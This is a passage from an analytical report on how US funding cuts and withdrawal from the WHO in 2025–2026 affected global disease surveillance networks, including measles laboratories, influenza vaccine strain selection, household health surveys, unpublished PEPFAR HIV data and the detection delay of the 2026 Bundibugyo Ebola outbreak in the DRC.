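Emergency funding fell faster than the base budget. The WHO received 40 percent less for humanitarian emergencies in 2025 than in 2024, a WHO official told AFP (The Peninsula, 2025). Donations to its Contingency Fund for Emergencies, which pays for the first stage of a response, dropped by more than 30 percent, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap*. The emergency appeal in the table is only a request, which the WHO reduced because donors were giving less, according to L'Orient Today's *WHO cuts appeal for health emergencies by a third to $1 billion* (2026). Other governments were also cutting aid, so the United States did not cause all of the decline.

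The WHO's finances later steadied. The shortfall in its 2026–2027 budget shrank from $1.7 billion in May 2025 to $1.06 billion in November, according to a Reuters story carried by GMA Network. It was still nearly $1 billion in May 2026, according to Think Global Health. In September 2026 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, denied that the WHO was in crisis and said he expected no new wave of cuts, the Russian state news agency РИА Новости reported in *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026).

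### What ended at USAID

The number of people at USAID supporting the response to outbreaks abroad fell from about 50 to six within the first weeks of the new administration, according to KFF. Nicholas Enrich, former acting head of USAID's global health bureau, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the bureau shrank from 783 positions to about 67 by 2 March 2025 (Enrich, 2025, *Statement of Nicholas Z. Enrich*). On one day in January, the bureau lost 374 contractors, including technical health experts and all of its support staff.

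The outbreak team lost 88 percent of its people in weeks, while the WHO lost 9 percent of its staff in a year. This difference is only weak evidence for Keohane's argument that established institutions can outlast the state that founded them, because the WHO also lost a much smaller share of its income.

After the freeze that interrupted sample transport, the administration terminated most of USAID's contracts, including STRIDES, a disease detection programme worth about $245 million. That sum should not be added to an annual loss, because USAID awards usually ran for several years and their stated values were often upper limits on spending.

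Congress appropriated $1.1 billion for health security work with individual countries in fiscal year 2026, less than the $1.25 billion in 2024 but much more than the administration had requested. This funding does not by itself bring back laboratory staff who were dismissed, and in August 2026 KFF still listed the status of the funds as something to watch. The administration also cancelled or suspended money for two international funds, CEPI, which supports vaccine development, and the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for outbreaks. The United States had given them $100 million and $250 million, respectively, in 2024.

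The fate of the CDC's posts abroad is harder to establish. KFF warned that announced reductions at the agency could weaken its health security work. In September 2026, *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (Samantaroy, 2026) described the future of the CDC's regional offices as unclear. Neither statement shows that a particular post closed.

The federal government also lost people who coordinated this work. The White House office for pandemic preparedness, created by Congress, had more than 20 experts under Biden. Six remained when the Trump administration took over, and all six had left by the end of June 2025, according to *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*, a Think Global Health article by one of the office's former leaders.

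### How the waiver failed in practice

The general humanitarian waiver for life-saving work, which Rubio issued on 28 January 2025, should have protected at least the response to outbreaks already under way. Enrich was in charge of applying it to global health from that day until USAID put him on leave on 2 March. On 1 February, just after Uganda found an Ebola outbreak, he approved Ebola work by three international organisations, and by 10 February his bureau had approved about 20 urgent activities.

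On 11 February an adviser in USAID's front office told the bureau to hold off on further approvals. On 13 February the agency's chief of staff, Joel Borkert, insisted that there had never been a pause. Under new guidance the next day, the bureau could no longer make the decision itself, and each request had to go through four more officials. The bureau repeatedly asked them to approve 72 activities, but according to Enrich they approved none.

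Surveillance did particularly badly. On 24 February two political appointees told the bureau to give low priority to Ebola, mpox, polio and "any monitoring and surveillance activities", and made clear that nothing on that list would get approval. Two days later the government terminated all or nearly all of the bureau's remaining awards.

Even approved work could not start, because the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had shut off access to USAID's payment systems. The International Organization for Migration was ready to expand Ebola screening at Uganda's main airport but could not draw the advance it needed.

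About 27,000 sets of protective equipment for the Ebola response were in a WHO warehouse in Kenya, but the order to leave the WHO barred USAID from working with the organization to move them. Enrich's team arranged for UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, to move them instead. The government then terminated the UNICEF agreement before any equipment had arrived.

The administration blamed USAID's staff. Peter Marocco, who ran foreign assistance at the State Department, accused them of "malicious over-compliance", meaning they had deliberately applied the freeze too strictly. He said the old payment system lacked proper controls, and that he had approved every Ebola programme he knew of. Elon Musk told a cabinet meeting that officials had accidentally stopped Ebola work and immediately restarted it. Tim Meisburger, a USAID appointee, was "appalled" that the migration agency would not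 begin screening because of what he called a short-term cash flow problem.

These quotations come from Enrich's statement, in which he was defending his staff and himself. But he gives dates and quotes emails, and KFF's account of the waiver matches his on permissions and payments. He is less consistent about approvals. He says he approved Ebola activities on 1 February, but later says that none of the Ebola activities had been approved. The most likely explanation is that USAID's leaders had stopped recognising the bureau's earlier approvals, as he says they told him on 24 February. Marocco may have been referring to those approvals, but they were of little use to organisations that could not get paid.

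### The proposal to stop funding the Pan American Health Organization

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) is the WHO's regional arm in the Americas, and the United States owes half of PAHO's membership fees. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would end American funding, calling PAHO and the WHO "corrupt organizations" and accusing them of yielding to political influence. In September 2026 this was still a proposal, and Congress could provide the money anyway. More than 100 former health and security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations had signed a letter supporting PAHO.

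PAHO had begun shrinking before Congress decided. Samantaroy reports that the United States owed it nearly $135 million in fees dating back to 2024. In response, PAHO cut its next budget by 17 percent and expects to go from 1,042 positions to about 869.

### Why spending is a poor measure of detection

Budgets record spending, but they don't show whether the money bought a working laboratory or a machine that nobody repairs. The American records also conflict. Congress cut health security money for individual countries by only 12 percent between 2024 and 2026, which suggests that little changed, while the collapse of USAID's outbreak team suggests that nearly everything did. Neither shows how many blood samples still reached a laboratory.

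Programme labels make this worse because they combine surveillance with treatment. The WHO's 2026 emergency appeal covers 36 emergencies, including the wars in Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine, where people also need doctors and medicine. One heading in the WHO's base budget covers both detecting and responding to emergencies. In March 2025 it had 58 percent of its approved money, while the heading for essential health services had 111 percent. We can't tell from these totals how much of the shortage affected detection. The American exit cannot explain the whole shortage, since the WHO's emergency work as a whole had only 52 percent of its approved money in September 2024, before Trump was elected.

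Before the cuts, researchers seldom measured how this spending affected detection. KFF credits improvements to American partnerships without a comparison group. Enrich cites a 2025 USAID memo that forecast up to 28,000 additional cases a year of Ebola and similar diseases as a result of the cuts, while KFF gives the figure as *more than* 28,000. The West African Ebola epidemic, the largest ever recorded, had about that many cases in total, so a repeat every year looks like a worst case. The forecast also came from officials who were trying to save the programmes. A better test would have compared detection delays in districts with and without American support before the cuts.

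## What happened to the measles, influenza and household survey networks

Three networks that relied on American support fared differently after January 2025. The laboratories that test for measles and rubella lost most of their central funding, and the publicly known replacement funding covers only part of the loss. The influenza network also lost money, but it recovered within about a year, and American scientists still take part. The Demographic and Health Surveys, which interview households in poorer countries, survived on a foundation grant that ends in 2028.

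### The measles and rubella laboratories

A doctor can't be sure that a child with a fever and a rash has measles, because rubella, roseola, scarlet fever and dengue can look similar. The Global Measles and Rubella Laboratory Network tests blood from such patients. A national laboratory looks for the antibodies that the body makes soon after infection, and should report the result within four days of receiving the sample. Some laboratories also read part of the virus's genetic sequence, which helps epidemiologists work out where an outbreak came from. Health officials can use the results to decide whether the district needs a vaccination campaign.

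The WHO coordinates the network. Each national laboratory sends a tenth of its samples, or at least 50 a year, to a regional laboratory for retesting, and gets full accreditation only if the two laboratories' results agree at least 90 percent of the time. Antoni, Ferrari and colleagues (2025), in *Progress towards measles elimination*, counted 745 laboratories in the network. In 2024 these received 558,235 samples and tested 90 percent of them. They had received 438,032 in 2023, so their workload was growing quickly just before the American cuts.

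The measles network's central work cost only about $8 million a year, and the CDC had funded it since the network began 25 years earlier, according to Michigan Public's *The Global Measles Laboratory is 'under severe threat of collapse'* (2025). Sources disagree over whether anyone else contributed. KUOW's *U.S. cuts funding for global network testing for measles* calls the United States the network's "sole funder", while the WHO Foundation (2025), which raises private money for the WHO, calls the CDC one of its largest funders. These descriptions probably cover different costs. Rich countries pay for their own laboratories and staff, so the American share could be close to 100 percent of the central costs but much lower for the network as a whole. The WHO Foundation also gives a larger figure, $22 million a year, which includes the WHO's wider measles and rubella programme.

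The CDC helped supply laboratories with test kits and chemicals. Since 2022 it had also trained 230 laboratory workers from 60 countries, according to its *Accelerating Measles and Rubella Testing in 120 Countries*. A new donor can buy test kits fairly quickly but can't easily replace the scientists who ran the training.

The money for the measles laboratory network came from the CDC, not USAID, according to Health Policy Watch's *Measles Vaccination, Disease Surveillance and Labs Hit Hardest by US Budget Cuts*. It ended because of the order to leave the WHO, not the freeze on foreign aid. Bloomberg's *As Measles Cases Surge in Texas, WHO’s Global Control Program Risks Collapse* reported in February 2025 that the WHO thought the network was close to collapse. In March a CDC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was still funding measles laboratories in the United States but not in other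 countries.

On 29 May 2025 the WHO Foundation launched an appeal for $3.6 million to keep the network functioning, sustain 20 priority laboratories and support the measles response in 22 African countries. The ELMA Vaccines and Immunization Foundation offered to match donations up to $2 million. The appeal raised $2 million, according to the WHO Foundation's *Disease Detection*. Half came from ELMA and the rest from the Skoll Foundation, Delta Philanthropies and individuals, so other donors seem to have given enough to claim only half of ELMA's offered match. The total was 56 percent of the target and a quarter of the network's yearly central cost.

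The WHO Foundation reports that this money kept testing and sample transport going without interruption. It has an interest in telling donors that their gifts worked, but the network does not appear to have collapsed. *Progress Toward Rubella and Congenital Rubella Syndrome Elimination* (Dahlke, Dautel and colleagues, July 2026) still described a network of 762 laboratories, including the CDC's own rubella laboratory. PAHO's *Measles deaths down 88% since 2000, but cases surge* had already reported more than 760 for 2024. These counts are weak evidence, because a laboratory can stay on the list after it runs out of test kits.

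Antoni and colleagues, writing ten months after the cuts began, expected "significant disruption" to the laboratories, followed by later and poorer-quality vaccination campaigns. The Measles & Rubella Partnership's *Measles Cases Surge as Immunization Coverage Stalls and Funding Falls* described the laboratory networks as already strained. Neither gave figures for closures or delayed tests. The most useful figure would be the number of samples received in 2025 or 2026, to compare with 558,235 in 2024. Without it, all that can be said is that in late 2026 the network still exists and its known replacement funding is well below what the CDC used to pay.

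In September 2026, Gavi's *Made in Africa* announced the first rapid diagnostic tests for measles, which should help health workers target vaccination during outbreaks. Using these tests in clinics could make up for some of the measles network's missing laboratory capacity, but the tests would not show where a strain came from.

### Why laboratory cuts don't explain the measles outbreaks

Several countries that had eliminated measles lost that status in the two years after the cuts, but the outbreaks began earlier. Antoni and colleagues counted 21 countries with large or disruptive outbreaks in 2021, 37 in 2022, 58 in 2023 and 59 in 2024. The number was again 59 in 2025, the first year of the cuts, according to Gavi's *Measles is making a comeback in some countries*. A country is counted only if it confirms at least 20 cases per million people in a year, so the steady total suggests that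 many countries could still confirm large outbreaks in 2025. However, the count would miss any outbreak that nobody confirmed.

Gaps in vaccination are a much better explanation for the return of measles. Stopping measles requires two doses for at least 95 percent of children in every community. In 2025, only 84 percent of the world's children received a first dose and 77 percent a second (Samantaroy, 2026, *Global Measles Vaccine Coverage Remains Fragile*). The countries that lost their elimination status in 2026 include the United States, Britain, Spain and Austria, which don't depend on American aid to test patients. In the United States, exemptions from school vaccination rose 18 percent in one year to a record high, according to Think Global Health's *Vaccine Preventable Disease*.

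Estimated measles cases worldwide fell from about 11 million in 2024 to 9.8 million in 2025. WHO's *Historic low in measles deaths, but immunization gaps threaten progress* (2026) gives an estimate of 72,000 deaths for 2025, down from an estimated 95,000 in 2024. These declines don't show that the laboratories are working well. Researchers produce the estimates with a model that combines reported cases with vaccination and population data, and the 2024 case estimate ranged from 3.4 million to 21 million. If laboratories test fewer samples, countries may report fewer cases, and measles can appear to decline when it hasn't.

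Slow testing could still make an outbreak larger by delaying a vaccination campaign, though worldwide totals can't show how often that happens.

### How influenza samples become a vaccine

Influenza viruses change so quickly that health authorities review the vaccine for every season. National influenza centres test samples from patients in more than 130 countries, report the results to a WHO database called FluNet, and send some of the viruses to seven larger laboratories, one of which is at the CDC. Scientists at these laboratories study the viruses' genes and how the viruses differ from earlier strains, then select vaccine candidates.

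The WHO convenes experts twice a year to choose influenza strains for vaccines, in February for the northern hemisphere and in September for the southern. About 50 scientists met in Istanbul in February 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026). They reviewed how the virus was evolving, how well the previous vaccine had worked and which strains would be easiest to produce in bulk. The WHO published its recommendations on 27 February. National regulators use these to choose strains for their own countries, and manufacturers then have until the autumn to make the vaccine. The same experts also recommend strains for vaccines against animal influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic.

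The United States supplied one of the seven large laboratories, data from its own patients, and experts with considerable influence over the final choice. Its payments to the WHO also helped pay for shipping samples between countries.

Some influenza reporting stopped within days of Trump's order. The WHO had not heard from the CDC since 24 January 2025, and the CDC was no longer reporting to FluNet, according to CIDRAP (2025). But the United States continued to report human infections with new types of influenza virus through the International Health Regulations, including a case in Iowa. Maria Van Kerkhove, a senior WHO official, expected no blind spot at the February 2025 meeting on vaccine strains, because the committee reviews data from the previous six months and already had many American samples. A year without American data would have been harder to work around. CDC scientists eventually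 joined the meeting.

The loss of American money had a more visible effect. Shipments of virus samples fell in 2025, which could have left the experts knowing less about how the virus was changing. Then many high-income countries began paying to send their own samples, and the WHO used its remaining money for shipments from poorer countries. By February 2026 the number of viruses shared had increased, according to Wenqing Zhang, who heads the WHO's work on respiratory threats. Dan Jernigan, who ran the CDC's centre for emerging infectious diseases until 2025, said the increase "does not mean things are back to normal" and doubted that the WHO could afford the system in the long term.

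The CDC took part in the Istanbul meeting by video, a month after the American exit. The US health department said its staff would share surveillance data and technical expertise, and that this did not change its position on withdrawal.

### Why Washington kept influenza and dropped measles

Russett suspected that the United States mainly supplied goods that benefited itself, which would explain American attendance in Istanbul. Americans need a vaccine that matches the viruses they will be exposed to next winter, and those viruses come from all over the world. Jennifer Nuzzo, who directs the Pandemic Center at Brown University, similarly thought the administration had found that it had no other way to protect the country.

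But the measles laboratories protect Americans too. William Moss of Johns Hopkins University explained in March 2025 that measles outbreaks in the United States began with infections from abroad, so detecting an outbreak early in another country reduces the risk at home. The administration still cut the laboratories' funding during a large outbreak in Texas and New Mexico. It also let the CDC stop reporting to FluNet in January 2025, when Americans needed a good influenza vaccine as much as they would a year later. Direct benefit to Americans therefore does not by itself explain what Washington kept.

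Cost may partly explain why the United States treated the influenza and measles networks differently. The CDC runs its influenza laboratory for domestic reasons as well, and joining a meeting by video costs very little. Supporting the measles network meant spending millions of dollars on laboratories abroad, which the administration had said it no longer wanted to do.

Influence may also matter. The United States could stay away and still use the WHO's published influenza recommendations, but a country that takes part can argue for a strain that is spreading among its own people. Olson would call this an individual reward for contributing, which a free rider doesn't get. Jernigan feared that attending only by video would weaken American influence, but the 2026 choice of strains doesn't show that it did. The new vaccine includes a variant that had caused a surge of cases in the United States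 and elsewhere, as well as a virus from Pennsylvania that the CDC had analysed. The United States had less influence to lose in the measles network, because other countries' laboratories could go on tracking measles whether or not Americans paid.

The influenza work cost less to continue and its meetings were more rewarding to attend, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered more. Political attention may also have changed between early 2025 and early 2026, since the CDC first went silent during the confused first weeks of the new administration.

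### The Demographic and Health Surveys

In the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), interviewers visit a representative sample of homes and ask about births, deaths, vaccination and other aspects of health. The surveys are much slower than laboratory testing and will not catch an outbreak in its first week, but they can show which groups of children are missing their vaccines. The WHO and UNICEF also use household surveys to help estimate how many children have had the measles vaccine, so losing surveys could eventually make those estimates less accurate.

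Researchers have relied on the programme for four decades. *In the wake of USAID cuts* (Abdel Ghany, Nur and colleagues, 2026) found at least 9,000 publications based on more than 400 of the programme's surveys in almost 100 countries. The poorest countries depend on it most. According to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026), it supplied 16 percent of the data on deaths of children under five in the United Nations' 2024 population estimates, but 57 percent for the least developed countries.

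The programme has two parts that need different kinds of support: the surveys, which national governments carry out with help from various donors, and a shared platform, which includes technical standards, quality checks and a free online archive. Kenya can use its own survey without the platform, but a researcher who wants to compare child deaths in Kenya and Nigeria needs both countries to have asked the same questions and defined their terms the same way. The platform is thus the more obvious global public good, and probably harder to fund, because no single country gets most of the benefit.

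In *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*, Jerving (2026) reports that USAID had given ICF, the American company that runs the programme, a $236.8 million contract for 2024 to 2029, or about $47 million a year. Abdel Ghany and colleagues note that between 2018 and 2024, governments and other donors added $1.46 for every dollar USAID invested in a given survey, which means the United States paid about 41 percent of survey costs. The platform seems to have depended more on American support than the surveys themselves did. Its archive relied on that support, which had been so steady that few people thought this a risk. USAID's staff abroad also often put health ministries in touch with ICF when a new survey was due.

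American funding ended in February 2025 with almost no warning. More than two dozen surveys stopped partway through, and the programme stopped distributing data to researchers. Its partnerships with research institutes in Malawi and Cameroon also ended. ICF used its own money to keep the archive running.

In July 2025 the Gates Foundation provided $39 million over three years, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The Gates money averages $13 million a year, a little over a quarter of what the USAID contract was worth. According to The DHS Program, it pays for the website, free access to the data, the completion of some surveys and new surveys in selected countries. The programme's user forum and online training materials remain available, but without active staff support. By May 2026 the effort had not yet covered surveys of health facilities, updates to the questionnaires or tools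 for training local staff.

The programme released six new datasets in the six months before May 2026. Fifteen surveys were then under way, compared with 25 when the programme closed in March 2025, though the drop overstates the damage if some of the original 25 have finished. Countries that had never used USAID money continued without interruption, while some others delayed their surveys or were still looking for funds. Mark Mather of PRB, an American population research organisation, expects the gap between countries to widen if the programme splits into separate national efforts, because better-resourced countries will continue and others will drop out.

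The archive may now be safer than it was before the cuts. In May 2026 ICF began looking for partners to host backup copies, which had seemed unnecessary while the US government was paying. The standards have fared worse, because ICF has paused the five-yearly revision of the core questionnaire, which takes input from experts around the world. The existing questions will work for a while but gradually become less useful as countries' health problems change.

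Abdel Ghany and colleagues see the American exit as a chance to fix an expensive programme in which a US company controlled access to other countries' data. They want the countries that carry out the surveys to lead the programme and publish the data on their own websites. This resembles Snidal's argument that a group can end up better off without its dominant member. The main difficulty is that each country will want to choose its own questions, but the results can be compared only if they all ask the same ones. Abdel Ghany and colleagues accept that some central leadership would still be needed, but want it based in the countries where the surveys take place.

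A United Nations task force plans to report on long-term options in March 2027, about a year before the Gates grant runs out. Jacob Adetunji of the Gates Foundation said the effort had had limited success in attracting other donors. He described the grant as three years to find a lasting solution and said, "I don't really know what the result will be."

### HIV data that exist but remain unpublished

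The United States can also weaken surveillance that it still funds. PEPFAR, its programme against HIV abroad, used to publish detailed quarterly figures on how many people had been tested for HIV, how many were receiving treatment and how many babies were born with the virus. A sudden drop in testing or treatment can be an early sign that HIV is resurging or that a country's clinics are struggling more generally.

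Since 2025 the administration has collected, cleaned and circulated 24 months of these data internally, but it has published only three months of them, in April 2026, according to Think Global Health's *World AIDS Day*. A freedom of information request and a lawsuit have not produced the rest. The unpublished figures cover the aid freeze and the closure of USAID, when they would have been most useful for judging the effects. The State Department gave no plan to release them on 1 December 2026, World AIDS Day, and said that awareness days are not a strategy. That does not justify withholding figures that the government used to publish every quarter.

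Health workers are still collecting the information, and the US government can still read it, but researchers, patients and other governments cannot. Surveillance data are a public good only if their owner publishes them. The same problem occurred on a smaller scale in early 2025, when the CDC did not send data to FluNet even though doing so would have cost very little.

Money from another donor can't replace the months of data that the State Department hasn't released. Household surveys can estimate how many people in a country have HIV, but they are too infrequent to show how many patients stopped treatment in a particular month of 2025. Partner governments could publish more of their own figures, but outsiders would still need to combine them into a comparable set. Even if the State Department releases the missing months, the data will already have lost much of their value as an early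 warning.

### Comparing the networks

The table applies the three measures of fragility (share, notice and replacement time) to the three networks. The measures don't fit HIV data, because that funding did not stop.

| | Measles laboratories | Influenza network | Household surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | about $8 million for central work | unclear | about $47 million under the USAID contract |
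| American share | nearly all of the central cost | one of seven main laboratories and part of the shipping money | about 41% of survey costs, probably more of the platform |
| Notice | almost none | almost none | almost none |
| Time to first known replacement | more than four months | within about a year | about five months |
| Extent of replacement | $2 million raised in 2025 | more viruses shared by February 2026 | about $13 million a year from Gates until 2028 |

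The measles laboratories were the cheapest of the three networks, but they did not find a new funder most easily. They cost $8 million a year, less than the Gates Foundation alone now gives the household surveys. Cost probably matters less than whether some other organisation already has a strong reason to pay. The influenza network recovered best. Its rich members already had their own laboratories and a direct use for the results, so paying for their own shipments was a small extra step. This is close to what Stone and colleagues' model predicts, with several modest contributions replacing part of a large one.

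The household surveys fit Keohane's argument poorly. They depended on a contract with one US agency, so they should have been more likely to disappear than a laboratory network run by the WHO. Yet a large donor agreed to fund them within five months, while the WHO's measles network raised much less. Keohane could reply that the programme had the useful features of an institution, including 40 years of common standards and an experienced staff, even though its legal basis was only a contract. But if any programme that survives counts as an institution, no evidence could show the theory to be wrong.

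The cases also show a flaw in the rough formula for fragility, which assumes that a new donor eventually replaces all the lost money. If the measles network lost $8 million in 2025 and gained $2 million, its shortfall that year equalled nine months of central spending and would keep growing in 2026 unless the WHO found money elsewhere. The household surveys had no major donor for five months, followed by a smaller programme with an end date. A better estimate would add up the unfunded part of each month's costs for as long as the gap lasts.

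All three networks had almost no notice, so it is impossible to tell from them how much a longer warning would have helped. Their outcomes are also hard to compare, because a virus sample that reaches a laboratory, a donation and a completed household survey are different kinds of success with no common scale.

Three well-known networks are also a poor guide to American-funded surveillance in general. Each had prominent users who could speak up for it, and an appeal or a conference panel leaves a public record. Abdel Ghany and colleagues note that the cuts also affected population censuses, the registration of births and deaths, and health information systems. A district registration office might close without an appeal or a news story, so the famous cases may make replacement look easier than it usually was. But journalists paid attention to the measles laboratories and the household surveys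 because American support for them was so large, so these cases could also exaggerate how much the average network depended on that support.

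## What the 2026 Ebola outbreak shows about detection after the cuts

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an Ebola outbreak in Ituri, a north-eastern province with a long-running rebel conflict. By 2 December laboratories had confirmed 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the virus was still spreading in 44 of the 69 health zones it had reached. The outbreak was the second largest Ebola outbreak, after the West African epidemic of 2014–2016.

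The 2026 Ebola outbreak is more direct evidence about detection than budgets and staff lists are. It began a year after the American cuts, in a province where American-funded groups used to watch for disease, and it spread for weeks or months before anyone identified it. Former USAID officials and aid organisations think the cuts delayed its discovery, but the State Department says they did not.

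### How long the virus spread unnoticed

Several related viruses cause Ebola disease. The most common one in the DRC, often called the Zaire type, has a licensed vaccine and a quick field test. The Ituri outbreak came from Bundibugyo virus, which has no approved vaccine or treatment. The virus had caused only two known outbreaks before, in Uganda in 2007 and in the DRC in 2012.

Nobody knows who was infected first. In *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) at the CDC used simulations to estimate when that first infection happened. Each simulated outbreak began with one person who caught the virus from an animal, and each infected person then passed it to a random number of others. The team kept the first 500 runs in which at least one person had died by 24 April and total deaths had reached an assumed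 number by 24 May. Assuming 50 deaths, the median date of the first infection was 19 February, and in half the runs it fell between 1 February and 8 March. Assuming 200 deaths moved the median back to 29 January. The true number of deaths was unclear, since the DRC had reported 10 confirmed deaths and 223 suspected ones.

Genetic evidence suggests a similar period. *Ebolaviruses, transmission and Bundibugyo* (Pačes and Liegertová, 2026) describes a study led by the DRC's national laboratory that started from 139 genomes. The study dated their common ancestor to 8 or 15 March, depending on the method, with a margin of error running from early February into April. This ancestor is the most recent virus from which all the sampled ones descend, so the first human infection could easily have been some weeks earlier. In August, the WHO's director for Africa, Mohamed Yakub Janabi, also put the start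 in February and said that health workers had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026).

There were some possible warnings in the region. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, list four that their disease-reporting programme, BEACON, picked up that spring:

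- On 9 March it reported a suspected Ebola case in North Kivu, the province next to Ituri. The laboratory results never became public.
- On 10 March it reported a death from a bleeding illness in distant Kasaï province. An Ebola test was negative.
- On 30 March came news of a cluster in Burundi, near the DRC border, that eventually made 35 people ill and killed five. Tests for more than 200 pathogens found nothing.
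- On 22 April South Sudan reported three suspected cases, and the first tests were negative.

Bhadelia and colleagues do not claim that any of these four clusters belonged to the Ituri outbreak. They point out that clusters in this region often go undiagnosed and that Ituri's stood out only because its case count kept rising. People noticed all four clusters and officials investigated, so the first stage of surveillance still worked in those places. Follow-up was weaker, and no public record shows what made these patients ill.

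In Ituri, Insurance Journal (2026) dates the first confirmed death to 20 April. According to WHO (2026), the first suspected patient was a health worker in Bunia, the provincial capital, who fell ill on 24 April and died within three days. Magome (2026) reports that field tests in Bunia on 30 April were negative because they were designed to detect the Zaire type. On 5 May the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in the mining area of Mongbwalu, where four health workers had died within four days. A response team investigated on 13 May. The national laboratory in Kinshasa analysed 13 samples the next day, and on 15 May it confirmed Bundibugyo virus in eight of them. The WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May.

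The detection delay was 85 days counting from 19 February, but only 21 days counting from 24 April. About 64 of the 85 days passed before the first suspected patient fell ill, six more before the negative field tests, and another 15 before the correct result. Much of the argument about this outbreak depends on which start date people use.

### Whether the delay was unusual

Think Global Health (2026) compared the outbreak with five others between 2000 and 2021, chosen to include the two largest and to cover four earlier American presidencies. It defined delay as the time from the first case to confirmation by health officials, but the first case had no firm date, so it relied mainly on the outbreak's size when officials announced it. At that point there were 246 suspected cases and 65 deaths, about five times as many cases as Guinea had when it announced its outbreak in March 2014. The West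 African epidemic took about six months to reach about the size of the DRC outbreak in late May.

Late detection, rather than fast spread, seems to explain most of the outbreak's size when it was announced. The genome study estimated that infections doubled about every 11.7 days. At that rate, which is not unusually fast, one infection grows to about 150 in 85 days. Mooring and colleagues also found no sign that each patient was infecting an exceptional number of people, but this is weak evidence because their estimate mostly reflected the value they had put into the model. The count of suspected cases is also uncertain because some of those patients turned out to have other illnesses. A comparison of five chosen outbreaks, with different viruses in different countries, can't isolate the effect of American funding.

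A second comparison uses many more outbreaks. *The cost of blind spots* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites a study of outbreaks reported to the WHO's African region between 2017 and 2019, when American programmes were running. The median time to detection was 8 days, the middle half of outbreaks took between 2 and 28 days, and detection got faster each year. Mirugwe, a public health researcher at Makerere University in Uganda, places the 2026 delay "well outside that historical range".

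That is true of a delay that began in February or March, but not of the 21 days from the first suspected case, which fall within the middle half of outbreaks in the study. A delay of more than 28 days would put the outbreak in the slowest quarter, but by definition one outbreak in four is that slow. The study also covered outbreaks in general, and a rare virus with symptoms like malaria's is harder to recognise than most. Mirugwe calls the evidence linking the delay to the cuts circumstantial.

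The boldest comparison is in *Ebola Containment in Central and West Africa* (del Olmo Suárez-Llanos, García-Vaz and Diago Navarro, 2026), from ISGlobal, a health research institute in Barcelona. It compares the Ituri outbreak with one in 2012 in Isiro, a town also in north-eastern DRC. According to the paper, the same virus caused both, but in 2012 foreign aid had kept surveillance working, and the outbreak ended after about 60 cases. The paper calls the pair "the closest thing to a controlled experiment" that the history of epidemics tends to produce, with undetected spread lasting weeks in 2012 and three months in 2026.

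### How long earlier outbreaks went undetected

The 2012 outbreak also spread for weeks before anyone identified it. One patient fell ill on 28 June, according to *Molecular analysis of the 2012 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, a case report from the European virology society ESCV. On 2 August the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières heard about four unexplained deaths in Isiro, and a laboratory in Uganda confirmed the virus on 16 August, seven weeks after that patient fell ill. The patient may not have started the main chain of infections, because later genetic work suggests that the virus may have entered the population more than once that year.

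The 2012 and 2026 outbreaks look most alike in the time from the first alarm to confirmation. In 2012, confirmation took 14 days from the first notice. In 2026, it took 10 days from the alert to the WHO, or 15 from the negative field tests. This stage did not become clearly slower, as it should have if the cuts had badly damaged the last stages of detection.

The 2007 outbreak in Uganda took longer to detect. *Filovirus Outbreak Detection and Surveillance* (MacNeil, Farnon and colleagues, 2011) dates the first identified case to 20 August 2007, and the CDC's laboratory in Atlanta confirmed the virus in November. The virus was new to scientists, which partly excuses the delay. In West Africa, the first person fell ill in December 2013, and officials declared the outbreak in March 2014.

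| Outbreak | Earliest case | Confirmed or declared | Delay | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, 2007 (Bundibugyo) | 20 August 2007 | November 2007 | about 3 months | 131 |
| DRC, 2012 (Bundibugyo) | 28 June 2012 | 16 August 2012 | 7 weeks | about 60 |
| West Africa, 2013–2016 (Zaire) | December 2013 | March 2014 | about 3 months | more than 28,600 |
| DRC, 2026, from first suspected case | 24 April 2026 | 15 May 2026 | 3 weeks | 12,550 by 2 December |
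| DRC, 2026, from modelled first infection | about 19 February 2026 | 15 May 2026 | 12 weeks | 12,550 by 2 December |

MacNeil and colleagues also listed ten outbreaks of Ebola and the related Marburg virus between 1976 and 2007 that reached at least 100 cases. The time from the first known case to an international response ranged from about six weeks to seven months. By that standard, 12 weeks in 2026 was ordinary for a large outbreak. But the list is biased towards slow detection, because outbreaks caught early rarely reach 100 cases.

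So the 2012 outbreak can't serve as a control for the 2026 one. Its detection delay was shorter than the one modelled for 2026, but the two delays were estimated with different methods, and nobody has run the CDC's model on the 2012 outbreak. The settings also differed. *The First 100 Days of Five Ebola Outbreaks* notes that the 2012 outbreak stayed within one health zone and Uganda's 2007 outbreak within one district, and that each had fewer than 50 identified cases after 100 days. In 2026 the virus reached a busy mining area in a province with 273,000 displaced people. The 2007 outbreak had a detection delay of about three months and ended at 131 cases, which suggests that late detection alone does not produce an epidemic of thousands.

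A well-funded system might still have done much better in 2026. Most of the formal health security partnerships date from after 2014, so American funding in 2007 or 2012 differed from funding in 2024, and the earlier delays show how the world performed with a thinner system. The fastest detection among Think Global Health's examples was in 2021, although health workers were then on high alert because of COVID-19.

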